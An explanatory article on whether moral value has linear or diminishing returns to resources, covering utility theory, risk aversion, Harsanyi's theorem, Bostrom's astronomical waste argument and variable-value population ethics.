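# Linear and diminishing returns to resources in ethics and decision theory

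## What linear and diminishing returns mean

Resources are general means, such as money, energy, matter or computing power, that an agent can turn into whatever it values. Returns to resources are linear, for an agent or on a moral view, if doubling the resources doubles the value they can produce, and diminishing if each further unit adds less value than the one before. The difference affects which gambles an agent should accept, whether it would rather fight over resources or divide them, and how much better a very large civilisation could be than a small one. Mathematicians have treated money as having diminishing returns since the eighteenth century. Whether moral value also has diminishing returns to resources is a newer and much less settled question.

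*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of a choice between $40 for sure and a ticket that is equally likely to pay $100 or nothing. The ticket pays $50 on average. The paper proposes training AI systems to prefer the $40, but the arithmetic is the same for a person.

Decision theorists model such choices with a utility function u, a numerical scale over outcomes. The expected utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, and under expected utility theory an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose the agent starts with nothing. If u(w) = w, where w is wealth in dollars, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 and the sure $40 has a utility of 40, so the agent takes the ticket. If instead u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), the sure $40 has a utility of 0.330. Winning $100 has a utility of 0.632 and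 winning nothing has a utility of 0, so the ticket's expected utility is 0.316 and the agent takes the $40.

The second agent refuses a higher average payout because its utility curve flattens. The first $40 raises its utility to 0.330, and the next $60 adds only another 0.302. Such a curve is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points lies below it, so the average of two utilities is less than the utility of the average. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. For the linear agent, the ticket's certainty equivalent is $50. For the concave agent, solving 1 − e^(−0.01c) = 0.316 gives about $37.99. The $12.01 shortfall from the average is the risk premium, the amount the agent would give up to avoid the risk. An agent is risk-averse in resources if its risk premium is positive and risk-neutral if it is zero.

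### Three relations that are easy to run together

A curve from resources to utility can combine three separate relations. The first is production, or how many meals, years of health or good lives a given amount of resources supports. The second is evaluation, or how much moral value those goods add up to. The third is choice under risk, or how an agent that already knows the value of each outcome ranks gambles among them. Each relation can be linear or curved regardless of the other two.

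Suppose that a person's welfare rises by one unit each time their yearly income doubles from a base of $1,000. Welfare is then log₂(income/1,000), so someone on $32,000 has five units. Another $32,000 would raise that person's welfare to six units, a gain of a fifth from twice the money. If the extra $32,000 instead supported a second person at the same standard of living, total welfare would double to ten units. Similarly, a yearly income of $1,024,000 gives one person ten units of welfare, but the same amount split equally among thirty-two people gives them 160 units in total.

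So welfare can be logarithmic in each person's income while total welfare is linear in resources. Concluding that moral value is also linear in resources requires a further premise, that value is the sum of everyone's welfare, as total utilitarianism holds. If value were instead the square root of total welfare, 160 units of welfare would have a value of 12.6 and 320 units a value of 17.9. Doubling the number of good lives would then add only 41 per cent to value, although every life in the larger population is as good as before. Value can also be linear in resources when neither step is linear. If goods grow with the square of resources and value grows with the square root of goods, value is proportional to resources.

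This makes it hard to infer an agent's values from its gambles. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an imaginary agent that wants only paperclips and is risk-neutral about them. If one more unit of resources always makes one more paperclip, and the agent knows this and acts on what it wants, it must be risk-neutral in resources too. An observer who sees it take the $40 can conclude that some part of that description is wrong, but not which part. Wire may have become scarce, so that later dollars buy fewer paperclips, or the agent may care less about the hundredth paperclip than about the first, or it may be confused.

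### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives

The numbers on a utility scale need to come from somewhere. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived them from preferences among lotteries, that is, gambles with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in an entry on rivals to expected utility, gives the conditions in roughly this form:

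- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, it likes A at least as well as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

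If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except that one can multiply it by a positive constant and add any constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

We can measure the utility of $40 in the opening example by setting the utility of nothing at 0 and of $100 at 1, then asking what chance of $100 the agent finds exactly as good as a sure $40. The linear agent answers 40 per cent and the concave agent about 52 per cent, so $40 has a utility of 0.40 for the first and about 0.52 for the second. Repeating the question for other sums gives the rest of each agent's utility curve.

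A utility curve obtained like this doesn't show how hard the agent would work for an extra dollar. On the curve 1 − e^(−0.01w), utility rises about 20,000 times as much between $10 and $11 as between $1,000 and $1,001. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, this implies only that the agent prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. Rich people often do work less for an extra dollar, but that is because they also care about the effort. An agent that didn't care about effort could work equally hard for a dollar at either level of wealth.

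A person's utility curve can be concave even if they would enjoy a second unit of a good as much as the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for sure to an even chance of two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares a lot about being certain of at least one. Expected utility theory gives both drinkers the same concave curve.

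Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a rival theory, separates risk aversion from diminishing marginal utility by adding a function r that sets how much weight a given probability of doing better receives. Suppose an agent has a linear utility function, so that each dollar matters as much as the last, and r(p) = p². The half chance of winning $100 then gets a weight of one quarter, so the ticket is worth $25 and the agent takes the $40 instead. Orthodox theorists equate risk aversion in money with diminishing marginal utility of money, but on Buchak's account it may have another source. Her theory gives up the independence condition in its general form, and critics argue that agents who do so will make inconsistent plans over time.

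Moral worth is even harder to infer from a utility curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, lists several views of what utility measures. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took it to be pleasure or happiness. Most contemporary decision theorists take it to be preference, which leaves no clear way to compare one person's units with another's. So if Alice's curve is flat where Bob's is steep, that alone doesn't show whether moving a dollar from Alice to Bob improves the world.

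John Broome reads utility as objective betterness. On that reading, the theorem can be used in an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, uses it this way, replacing "the agent prefers" with "is better than". The series sets human extinction without a morally valuable successor at 0 and a best feasible future, one at about the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. The value of any other future is then the probability p at which that future, guaranteed, is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Without a fixed zero, talk of doubling value would make no more sense than calling 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C.

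This definition derives value from rankings of gambles. So if a view gives one future a hundred times the value of another, it ranks a gamble with slightly more than a 1% chance of the first future, and extinction otherwise, above a guarantee of the second. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that someone could accept this ranking and still hold that taking such gambles is forbidden.

### Bernoulli's logarithm and the Arrow–Pratt measure

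Daniel Bernoulli gave the first well-known mathematical form to the idea that a gain matters less to the rich than to the poor, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), the English translation of a Latin paper of 1738. He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. He thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The average payout is 10,000 ducats for both men, so the ticket's worth to each of them cannot simply be its average payout.

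Bernoulli hypothesized that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. In symbols, dy = b·dx/x, which makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth. On this rule the ticket is worth about 1,318 ducats to someone with a fortune of 100, and about 9,545 to someone with 100,000. His aim was to price risks. He calculated, for instance, that a merchant with a one-in-twenty chance of losing a cargo worth 10,000 rubles should pay 800 rubles to insure it only if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles.

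He offered no measurements of welfare to support the rule, only his judgement that it was highly probable for most people, and he restricted it to one person at different levels of wealth. He also gave an exception. If a rich prisoner has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom, the second 2,000 may well be worth more to him than the first.

Economists later compared the risk aversion implied by two curves, or by one curve at two levels of wealth, using the Arrow–Pratt measure, −u″(w)/u′(w), named after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. It divides the bend of the curve, its second derivative u″, by the slope u′, because doubling every utility doubles u″ without changing any choice, but leaves the ratio the same. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, related such a measure to the premium a person would pay to avoid a risk. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in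 *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, credit him with showing that the ratio measures local risk aversion, meaning aversion to small risks around a given level of wealth.

The ratio is 0 for a straight line. For Bernoulli's logarithm it is 1/w, so a person becomes more willing to take a given gamble as they get richer. They take the sure $40 if they have less than $80, and the ticket if they have more. For u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw) the ratio is α at every level of wealth, which is why economists call this function constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 takes the $40 whether it starts with nothing or with a million dollars.

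The Arrow–Pratt measure also gives a quick estimate of the risk premium. The textbook section *13.4 Risk Aversion* shows that, for a gamble with small variance, the premium is approximately half the variance times the measure. The $100 ticket has a variance of 2,500, so with α = 0.01 the estimate is $12.50, close to the exact $12.01.

### Kinds of curve

For questions about very large amounts of resources, the most important feature of a curve is how it behaves as resources grow without limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse sort moral views by the most value anyone could attain with a given stock of resources R. One simple formula for each kind of view shows how much they differ.

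| Kind | Example | R = 1 | R = 100 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlinear | V = R² | 1 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Linear | V = R | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Sublinear but unbounded | V = √R | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Bounded | V = R/(R + 100) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Bernoulli's logarithm is sublinear but unbounded, meaning that it grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit, whereas CARA is bounded. Both bounded and unbounded functions appear in a 1728 letter by the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer, which Bernoulli reprinted. Cramer wanted to explain why no sensible person would pay 20 ducats to play a game whose average payout is infinite. The game offers one ducat if a coin lands heads on the first toss and doubles the prize for each further toss needed. Cramer first supposed that sums above 2²⁴ ducats, nearly 17 million, bring no further satisfaction, and got a value of 13 ducats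 for the game. He then supposed that satisfaction grows with the square root of the sum, and got a little under three ducats.

The two kinds differ in how they value small chances of very large prizes. On the square-root curve, a 1 per cent chance of any prize above a million units is better than a sure 100 units. On the bounded curve in the table, the sure 100 units score 0.50, while a 1 per cent chance of a prize of any size scores less than 0.01.

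Superlinear views have few defenders. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that such views justify accepting a high probability of extinction in exchange for a chance of settling space slightly faster. They also set aside unbounded sublinear views, because they think these have almost all the problems of bounded views and the main problems of linear ones. That judgment is debatable, but it explains why they mostly discuss linear and bounded views.

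### From households to galaxies

A household meets its most urgent needs first and spends each later sum on something less pressing, which is enough to make its returns concave. It also has a fixed number of people and a fixed number of hours in the day, so an extra coat is of little use once everyone has one.

At a large enough scale, nothing comparable has to stay fixed. A second galaxy has its own stars and room for people, so a civilisation could do there whatever it did in the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, and they treat the universe as roughly uniform at that scale. They grant that returns may rise or fall at some scales for practical reasons, such as larger societies gaining more from specialisation and trade, but they assume that these effects level off. This argument is about production. If moral value itself has diminishing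 returns, a second galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth less than the first even if the argument is right.

A curve with diminishing returns can also be nearly linear over a short stretch. Bernoulli noticed that when the possible gains are tiny compared with a person's wealth, the curve is almost straight over that range, and the ordinary average is a good guide. The same is true of CARA when the stakes are small compared with 1/α. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an agent with α = 0.000001 that is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and an even chance of $2,001, so it is nearly risk-neutral at those stakes. But the same agent would prefer $700,000 for sure to an even chance of unlimited wealth.

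## The argument that moral value is linear in resources

The argument from a second galaxy concerns only production. It takes one more premise to turn it into an argument about moral value:

1. Replication: at large scales, twice the resources can support twice as many copies of the best arrangement of resources, whatever that is.
2. Separability: the value of each copy does not depend on how many others exist.
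3. So the most value anyone can attain is proportional to the resources available.

An arrangement is any self-contained use of resources, such as a city, a planet with a long history or a single happy mind. Its value-efficiency is the value it adds per unit of resources, and e is the highest value-efficiency possible. If the total value is the sum of the arrangements' values, R units of resources can yield at most eR, however they are divided. Using them all to make copies of the most efficient arrangement yields exactly eR, apart from any remainder too small for another copy.

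The conclusion concerns attainable value, so it is compatible with a civilisation doubling its resources, wasting the addition and gaining nothing. The argument doesn't assume that pleasure is what matters, since the best arrangement of resources could consist of friendships or works of art.

### From separability to a sum

Much of the appeal of separability comes from an objection to average utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is as good as the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Suppose a couple could have a child with a welfare of 50. If everyone else averages 49, the birth improves the world. If it turns out that the ancient Egyptians lived so well that the average is really 51, the same birth makes the world worse. But the welfare of the ancient Egyptians seems irrelevant to whether the birth makes the world better. *Egyptians Aliens and Okies Against the Sum of Averages*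 credits the objection to Jeff McMahan (1981) and the Egyptian example to Derek Parfit (1984).

According to the same paper, the simplest way to avoid every objection of this kind is to accept separability between all pairs of individuals. Together with other plausible conditions, such as impartiality between people and the principle that benefiting someone without harming anyone else is an improvement, this yields an additive view. Additive views include total utilitarianism, critical-level utilitarianism, which counts only the welfare in each life above some threshold, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, for example by adding up the square roots of people's welfare. Given replication, all of these views have linear returns, provided that the best lives clear the threshold. A million copies of a life add a million times as much value as one copy, even on a prioritarian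 view with diminishing returns within each life. The paper also cautions that some violations of separability are less objectionable than others, so the example of the Egyptians alone doesn't establish separability between all pairs of individuals.

An additive formula also leaves open how much better one outcome is than another, because it only ranks them. The square root of total welfare gives the same ranking as total welfare when no risk is involved, but it has diminishing returns, and this can change which gambles are worth taking. Suppose value is the square root of the number of flourishing planets, and a civilisation can either settle one new planet for sure or take a 40 per cent chance of settling four. If no other planets flourish, the sure planet is better, with a value of 1 against the gamble's expected value of 0.8. If 100 distant planets flourish whatever the civilisation does,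 the gamble is better, with an expected value of 0.4 × √104 + 0.6 × √100, about 10.079, against √101, about 10.050, for the sure planet. The better choice therefore depends on planets that it doesn't affect, which separability was meant to rule out.

A CARA curve over the number of planets passes this test, because it ranks gambles the same way regardless of what already exists. It fails a stricter test, which requires the value of a gamble to depend only on the prospects of each planet taken separately. Suppose two planets each have a half chance of flourishing. In one gamble they flourish or fail together, and in the other exactly one flourishes. Each planet has the same prospects in both gambles, but if n flourishing planets have a value of 1 − e^(−n), the first gamble has an expected value of 0.432 and the second has 0.632. The two gambles are equally good on a linear view, while the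 second is better on every strictly concave view. Someone who accepts expected utility theory and thinks that only the prospects of each part matter has to treat value as a sum. MacAskill and Moorhouse hold that only linear views are separable at large scales, which is right if separability covers gambles in this way but not if it covers only outcomes that are certain.

### What Harsanyi's theorem adds

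Indifference between shared and opposed fates is also the key step in the best-known argument for adding up welfare, which the economist John Harsanyi gave in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). In its modern form, his aggregation theorem assumes that each person's good and the overall good both satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes the ex ante Pareto principle: a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

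*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) proves it for two people dividing fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. An apple has utility a for Ann, and a strawberry has utility s for Bob. Moral value is 0 if both get coconuts and 1 if both get bananas. Let w be the moral value of Ann getting a banana and Bob a coconut, and v the moral value of the reverse.

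For Ann, an apple is as good as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. So if Bob has a coconut either way, giving Ann the apple has a moral value of aw. Giving Bob the strawberry while Ann has a coconut has a value of sv. In one coin flip, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Each person has the same chance of getting each fruit in both flips, so by the Pareto principle the flips are equally good. If x is the value of giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, then 0.5x = 0.5aw + 0.5sv, so x = aw + sv.

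An egalitarian can object to the comparison of the coin flips because one flip always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off and the other never does. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for risky prospects.

Greaves mainly addresses a different objection, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark. They argue that numbers derived from choices among gambles may not measure well-being, so a sum of them isn't utilitarianism. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" didn't pick out any one numerical scale, and that Harsanyi was free to supply one. The dispute matters less for returns to resources than one might expect, because overall value is a sum across people whether or not the numbers measure well-being.

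Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover changes in the number of people. Greaves states it for a fixed, finite population and sets population questions aside. With a fixed population, total and average welfare rank everything the same way, and *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi describing social welfare as the arithmetical mean of everyone's utility. So one can accept his theorem and deny that twice as many happy people are twice as good. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) derive total utilitarianism for populations of different sizes in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, but they need a separate result to do so.

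### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the standard illustration of how much is at stake if value is a sum. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how many lives humanity forgoes by not yet having settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. He cites estimates that advanced technology could use the resources of one star to perform 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. On these figures, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated minds at a time. If each life lasts about a century, each century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he repeats the calculation with 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star. That gives 10²³ people at a time, and more than 10¹³ potential lives lost per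 second.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than faster technological progress, even though these figures seem to make progress the most urgent of all causes. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the stars stay equally usable for one billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of the possible lives, about the same loss as a one-percentage-point fall in the probability of ever settling the stars. He says that cutting existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential, by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

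That ranking doesn't require linear returns. If value were the square root of the number of lives, raising the chance of survival from 99 to 100 per cent would be worth a delay of nearly 20 million years out of the billion, because the lives lost to the delay would add the least value. Linearity matters more when comparing survival with doing good in the present. The smaller of Bostrom's estimates implies about 10³⁰ lives over a billion years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10²⁴ lives on a linear view. If value levelled off at the equivalent of a trillion lives, the same reduction would be worth at most a million lives. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) make the general point that arguments from the sheer number of future people seem to presuppose additivity, although they think these arguments may still work without it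 if the background population is large enough.

Bostrom's argument assumes that value is "aggregative", meaning that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other people are happy. It also assumes that value doesn't shrink merely because it comes later. He thinks both assumptions can be relaxed. If part of the good is diversity, which a growing population produces ever more slowly, it may be enough that another significant part is aggregative. For example, if n lives have a value of n + 1,000√n, the linear term makes up half of the total at a million lives and 99.9 per cent at a trillion. But this works only if the parts are added together. If value is instead the square root of the product of welfare and diversity, and diversity has stopped growing, value grows only with the square root of the population.

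### New lives and longer lives

Replication looks weakest when the number of people is fixed. If welfare rises by one unit each time a person's income doubles, as in the earlier example, then doubling everyone's income adds one unit of welfare per person, however rich they already are. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, raised this objection to MacAskill in an online debate that Tremlett (2025) hosted, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. He took value to be strictly concave in resources for a fixed population. He said that doubling the population might double value, but that it isn't clear this counts as doubling resources.

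MacAskill answered that twice as many people would need twice as many resources. He agreed that returns diminish for a fixed population with current technology, but suggested that they might become linear even for a fixed population if people could extend their lives indefinitely and well-being were proportional to the number of happy years. Bostrom had considered a similar possibility. Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means, but future technology might turn material resources into greater mental powers and a far longer subjective life, and it is not obvious that the marginal value of resources would then fall sharply.

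Adding new lives does restore linear returns, but those lives may be more modest than people imagine. On the same welfare formula, $1,024,000 a year produces the most welfare, about 543 units, when it supports 377 people on about $2,716 each. Doubling the money then doubles the number of such people, so total welfare is linear in money, but each person has a welfare of only 1.4. The exact figures depend on the formula. In general, a total utilitarian spends on each person until a further dollar would add more welfare by supporting someone new. Someone who prefers a few excellent lives to many modest ones can accept that doubling resources could double the number of lives, and still deny that the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it.

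Economies of scale could also make value grow more than proportionally with resources. Suppose a civilisation with total resources R must spend a fixed amount F once, on research that every region then uses, and that value is proportional to R − F. Doubling resources from 2F to 4F triples value, but doubling them from 200F to 400F multiplies it by only about 2.005, so the advantage of size fades as resources grow. Gains from specialisation and trade might fade too, since distant galaxies can trade very little.

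Coordination problems are a weaker objection to linearity than they seem. A civilisation that finds two galaxies too hard to govern together can run them separately, and if value is separable, the two are then worth twice as much as one. Returns would still diminish if the galaxies fought each other, or if the more distant resources had decayed by the time anyone reached them.

MacAskill argued that average utilitarianism is approximately linear in resources as long as at least one possible individual has well-being that is linear in resources. He was replying to a participant in Tremlett's symposium who had offered it as an example of a view without linear returns, which it seems to be because copies of a happy life don't raise the average. One could create that individual, whom MacAskill called Mr Utility Monster, and give him all the resources, R. If his welfare is k per unit of resources,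 and N other people have a total welfare of S, the average is (S + kR)/(N + 1), which is linear in R. The slope is k/(N + 1), compared with k for total utilitarianism, but multiplying all values by a positive constant changes no choices. If there are no other people, N and S are zero and the average is kR.

The reply depends on some possible mind being able to keep turning resources into welfare at a constant rate. If any individual's welfare grows at best logarithmically with resources, average utilitarianism has logarithmic returns, and creating more people doesn't change that. Average utilitarianism can therefore reach linear returns only through a single life with enormous welfare, whereas total utilitarianism can also reach them through many ordinary lives.

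### What linearity demands of a good future

If moral value is linear in resources, a future can be wonderful and still achieve only a tiny fraction of the value it could have. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an ideal society that spreads across the Milky Way when 20 billion galaxies are in reach. It would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, assuming that nobody put the other galaxies to extremely good use. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of a best feasible future. The share of value a future achieves is roughly the share of resources used multiplied by their average value-efficiency, measured as a fraction of the best efficiency. A civilisation that used 80 per cent of the resources at 60 per cent of the best efficiency would therefore achieve 48 per cent of the value, slightly less than a mostly great future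 requires.

Bostrom's advice to focus on existential risk therefore doesn't settle what someone with a linear view should prioritise, since the futures in which humanity survives may differ enormously in value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, on the grounds that many other interventions rival risk reduction in expected value.

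How demanding this is depends on how many uses of resources come close to the best one. If value is a sum over self-contained arrangements, a best future consists of as many copies as possible of the most value-efficient kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this kind of arrangement might be a planet lasting for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They think value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning a small fraction of uses achieves far more value than the rest, so most of the likely uses would fall far short of the best.

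MacAskill and Moorhouse argue partly by analogy. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have fat tails, and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes seems to as well. But cities and citations grow partly because success attracts more success, and it's unclear why the moral value of a unit of energy should follow the same pattern. Health programmes are a closer match, but donors who compare them can move their money to the best ones, and future people might do the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse deliberately ask how the future would go if people tried no harder than today to bring about the very best outcomes. That is a reasonable question, but the answer depends on what people would pursue instead and how closely it overlaps with what is good. It can't be inferred from the spread of value across all possible uses of resources.

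MacAskill and Moorhouse also appeal to the range of human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of ecstatic love, and Dostoevsky described moments before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that both men were probably exaggerating, but they also point to a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. It isn't clear that people can make such ratios precise. Intensity also differs from value and from value per unit of resources, since a mind capable of more intense experiences might need more resources to run.

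A toy model gives a more general reason. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value is about 0.03, while the best one future in a thousand reaches about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach at least half that. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the value of a single arrangement may be a product of factors in the same way. The result depends heavily on the factors being independent, but a wiser society might tend to do better on all of them at once. In the extreme case where all five factors are always equal, about 13 per cent of futures reach at least half the value of the best one in a thousand.

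Their last reason is that anyone merely uncertain whether the distribution is fat-tailed should have a fat-tailed expected distribution, because the possible extremes remain after averaging. They say this makes the argument fairly robust. It shows that a large part of the expected value may lie in the extreme cases, but not that a mostly great future is improbable. Suppose someone gives even odds to two hypotheses, one that half of all likely uses reach half of the best efficiency and the other that only one in a million does. That person should think that a randomly chosen likely use has about a 25 per cent chance of reaching half of the best efficiency.

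The claim that a linear view requires most of the accessible resources is better supported than the claim that it requires a very specific use of them. The first claim follows from linear returns and the size of the universe, while the second depends on the shape of the efficiency distribution, which is largely a guess.

Even a classical utilitarian, who counts every happy life equally, might not have linear returns to resources in practice. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider one who aims to maximise the probability of producing infinite value. This person would try the most promising methods first. If three independent methods cost the same and have chances of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent, the chance of success is 10 per cent after trying one, 14.5 per cent after two and 16.6 per cent after all three. Since no probability can exceed 1, there is a limit to how much further resources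 can help.

Returns could also diminish if the aim were acausal trade (cooperating with civilisations too distant to contact, by predicting how they reason) or trade with beings who might be simulating our world, because we would trade with the best partners first. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that these aims would still require very specific and unusual uses of resources. They also question whether returns would diminish, because on some ways of representing infinite value a larger infinity is better than a smaller one, and a utilitarian who could produce one infinite good would go on to produce as many as possible.

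## Moral views on which further resources add less

Someone who accepts replication can still deny separability and hold that the lives in a second galaxy would add less because so many others already exist. Some people believe this because extra people seem to matter less once there are plenty. Others think that a universe of near-identical lives would be impoverished however happy those lives were, or find it hard to believe that a free and happy society could be worth almost nothing compared with what is physically possible.

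### Variable-value theories

Suppose a government could double the number of people on Earth without harming anyone or using up scarce resources, and the new people would live as well as the existing ones. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, calls this the Double Population Policy. A total utilitarian has to say that it would make things twice as good. Many people would expect a much smaller gain, although some of them would think doubling the population very important if it were tiny.

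Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, set out principles on which adding people has more value when the population is small than when it is large. Philosophers call theories of this kind variable-value theories. Yew-Kwang Ng examined another variable-value theory in 1989. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, write the value of a population as its average welfare multiplied by f(N), where N is the number of people who ever live and f is an increasing, concave function.

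If f(N) were N, the view would be total utilitarianism, and if f were constant, it would be average utilitarianism. An example in between is f(N) = 100(1 − e^(−N/100)), with N in billions, which never exceeds 100 however many people live. Doubling the population from 10 to 20 billion at the same average welfare raises f from 9.5 to 18.1, so value rises by 90 per cent. Doubling it from 200 to 400 billion raises f from 86.5 to 98.2, a gain of 14 per cent.

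These theories are attractive mainly because they avoid what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very well-off people, some larger population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better. Total utilitarianism implies this conclusion. On the formula above, 10 billion people with a welfare of 50 have a value of about 476, while no number of people with a welfare of 1 can have a value above 100.

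The function f flattens as the number of people grows, but a civilisation can still spend more on each person. Once f is close to its limit, the returns to resources therefore depend, as on average utilitarianism, on how one individual's welfare can grow with resources. They are bounded only if individual welfare also has a ceiling.

A variable-value theory can also imply that it is bad to create a happy person. When N is large, an extra person hardly raises f, so a below-average life mainly lowers the average. With the same formula, a new life must have welfare above about 5 per cent of the average to improve the world if 10 billion people ever live, and above about 93 per cent if 400 billion do. Hudson argued in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* that Hurka's compromise is no improvement on average or total utilitarianism, partly because of such cases. Sider (1991), in *Might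 theory X be a theory of diminishing marginal value?*, replied that some compromise theories escape the objection. But the theory he examined can rank an unequal population above an equal population of the same size that has more total welfare, and Spears and Stefánsson note that Sider rejected it because of implications like this.

Spears and Stefánsson ask how flat f can be if adding a very well-off person must never make the world worse. They take f(N) = N^α, with α between 0 and 1, and suppose that the average person across all of history will be three times as well off as a professor in a rich country today. Adding one such professor lowers the average by a fraction 2/(3N) and raises N^α by a fraction α/N, so it avoids making the world worse only if α is at least two thirds. If the average person will be five times as well off, α has to be at least 0.8. But with α at two thirds, a population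 of about 32 million people, each with a welfare of 0.1, is better than one of 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 100, which is unlikely to appeal to anyone who adopted the theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

The published version of *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (Spears and Stefánsson 2024) describes theories calibrated like this as "nearly totalist". This fits how they rank small changes to a large population, but it fits large differences in scale less well. With α at two thirds, a thousand times as many equally good lives have only a hundred times the value. The calibration also depends on an optimistic forecast. If the average person will be only a tenth better off than the professor, α can be as low as 0.09.

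### Variety and near-duplicates

In the argument for linear returns, the best use of a large stock of resources is to make as many copies as possible of one ideal arrangement. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, calls this the Monoculture Problem and treats it as an objection. MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, they all live very good but very different lives, while in Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but almost every established theory of population ethics either favours Homogeneity or can't compare the two.

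Two widely accepted principles together favour Homogeneity over Variety. Raising everyone in Variety to the welfare of its best-off person is an improvement by the Pareto principle. Replacing all these people with copies of the best-off person then leaves the number of people at each level of welfare unchanged, so the result is equally good by the principle of anonymity. Someone who prefers Variety has to restrict these principles to comparisons in which the kinds of lives stay the same.

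MacAskill appeals to the intuition that most of us, given an extraordinarily long life, would choose many different wonderful experiences over reliving the best one endlessly, even if we were guaranteed never to get bored. He also thinks the first copy of Michelangelo's *David* has more value than later replicas, and that reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. He accepts that variety is useful for learning and is a sensible hedge for anyone unsure what is valuable, but he doesn't think this fully explains the intuition that variety matters. The comparison with a long life is weaker than it looks, though, because in Homogeneity nobody lives through the repetition.

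In his proposal, every possible kind of experience has a place on a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each experience adds intensity to its own spot and the area around it, in proportion to its welfare. A concave function then converts the intensity at each spot into value. The value of the world is the sum of these values over all spots, with negative experiences counted separately and subtracted.

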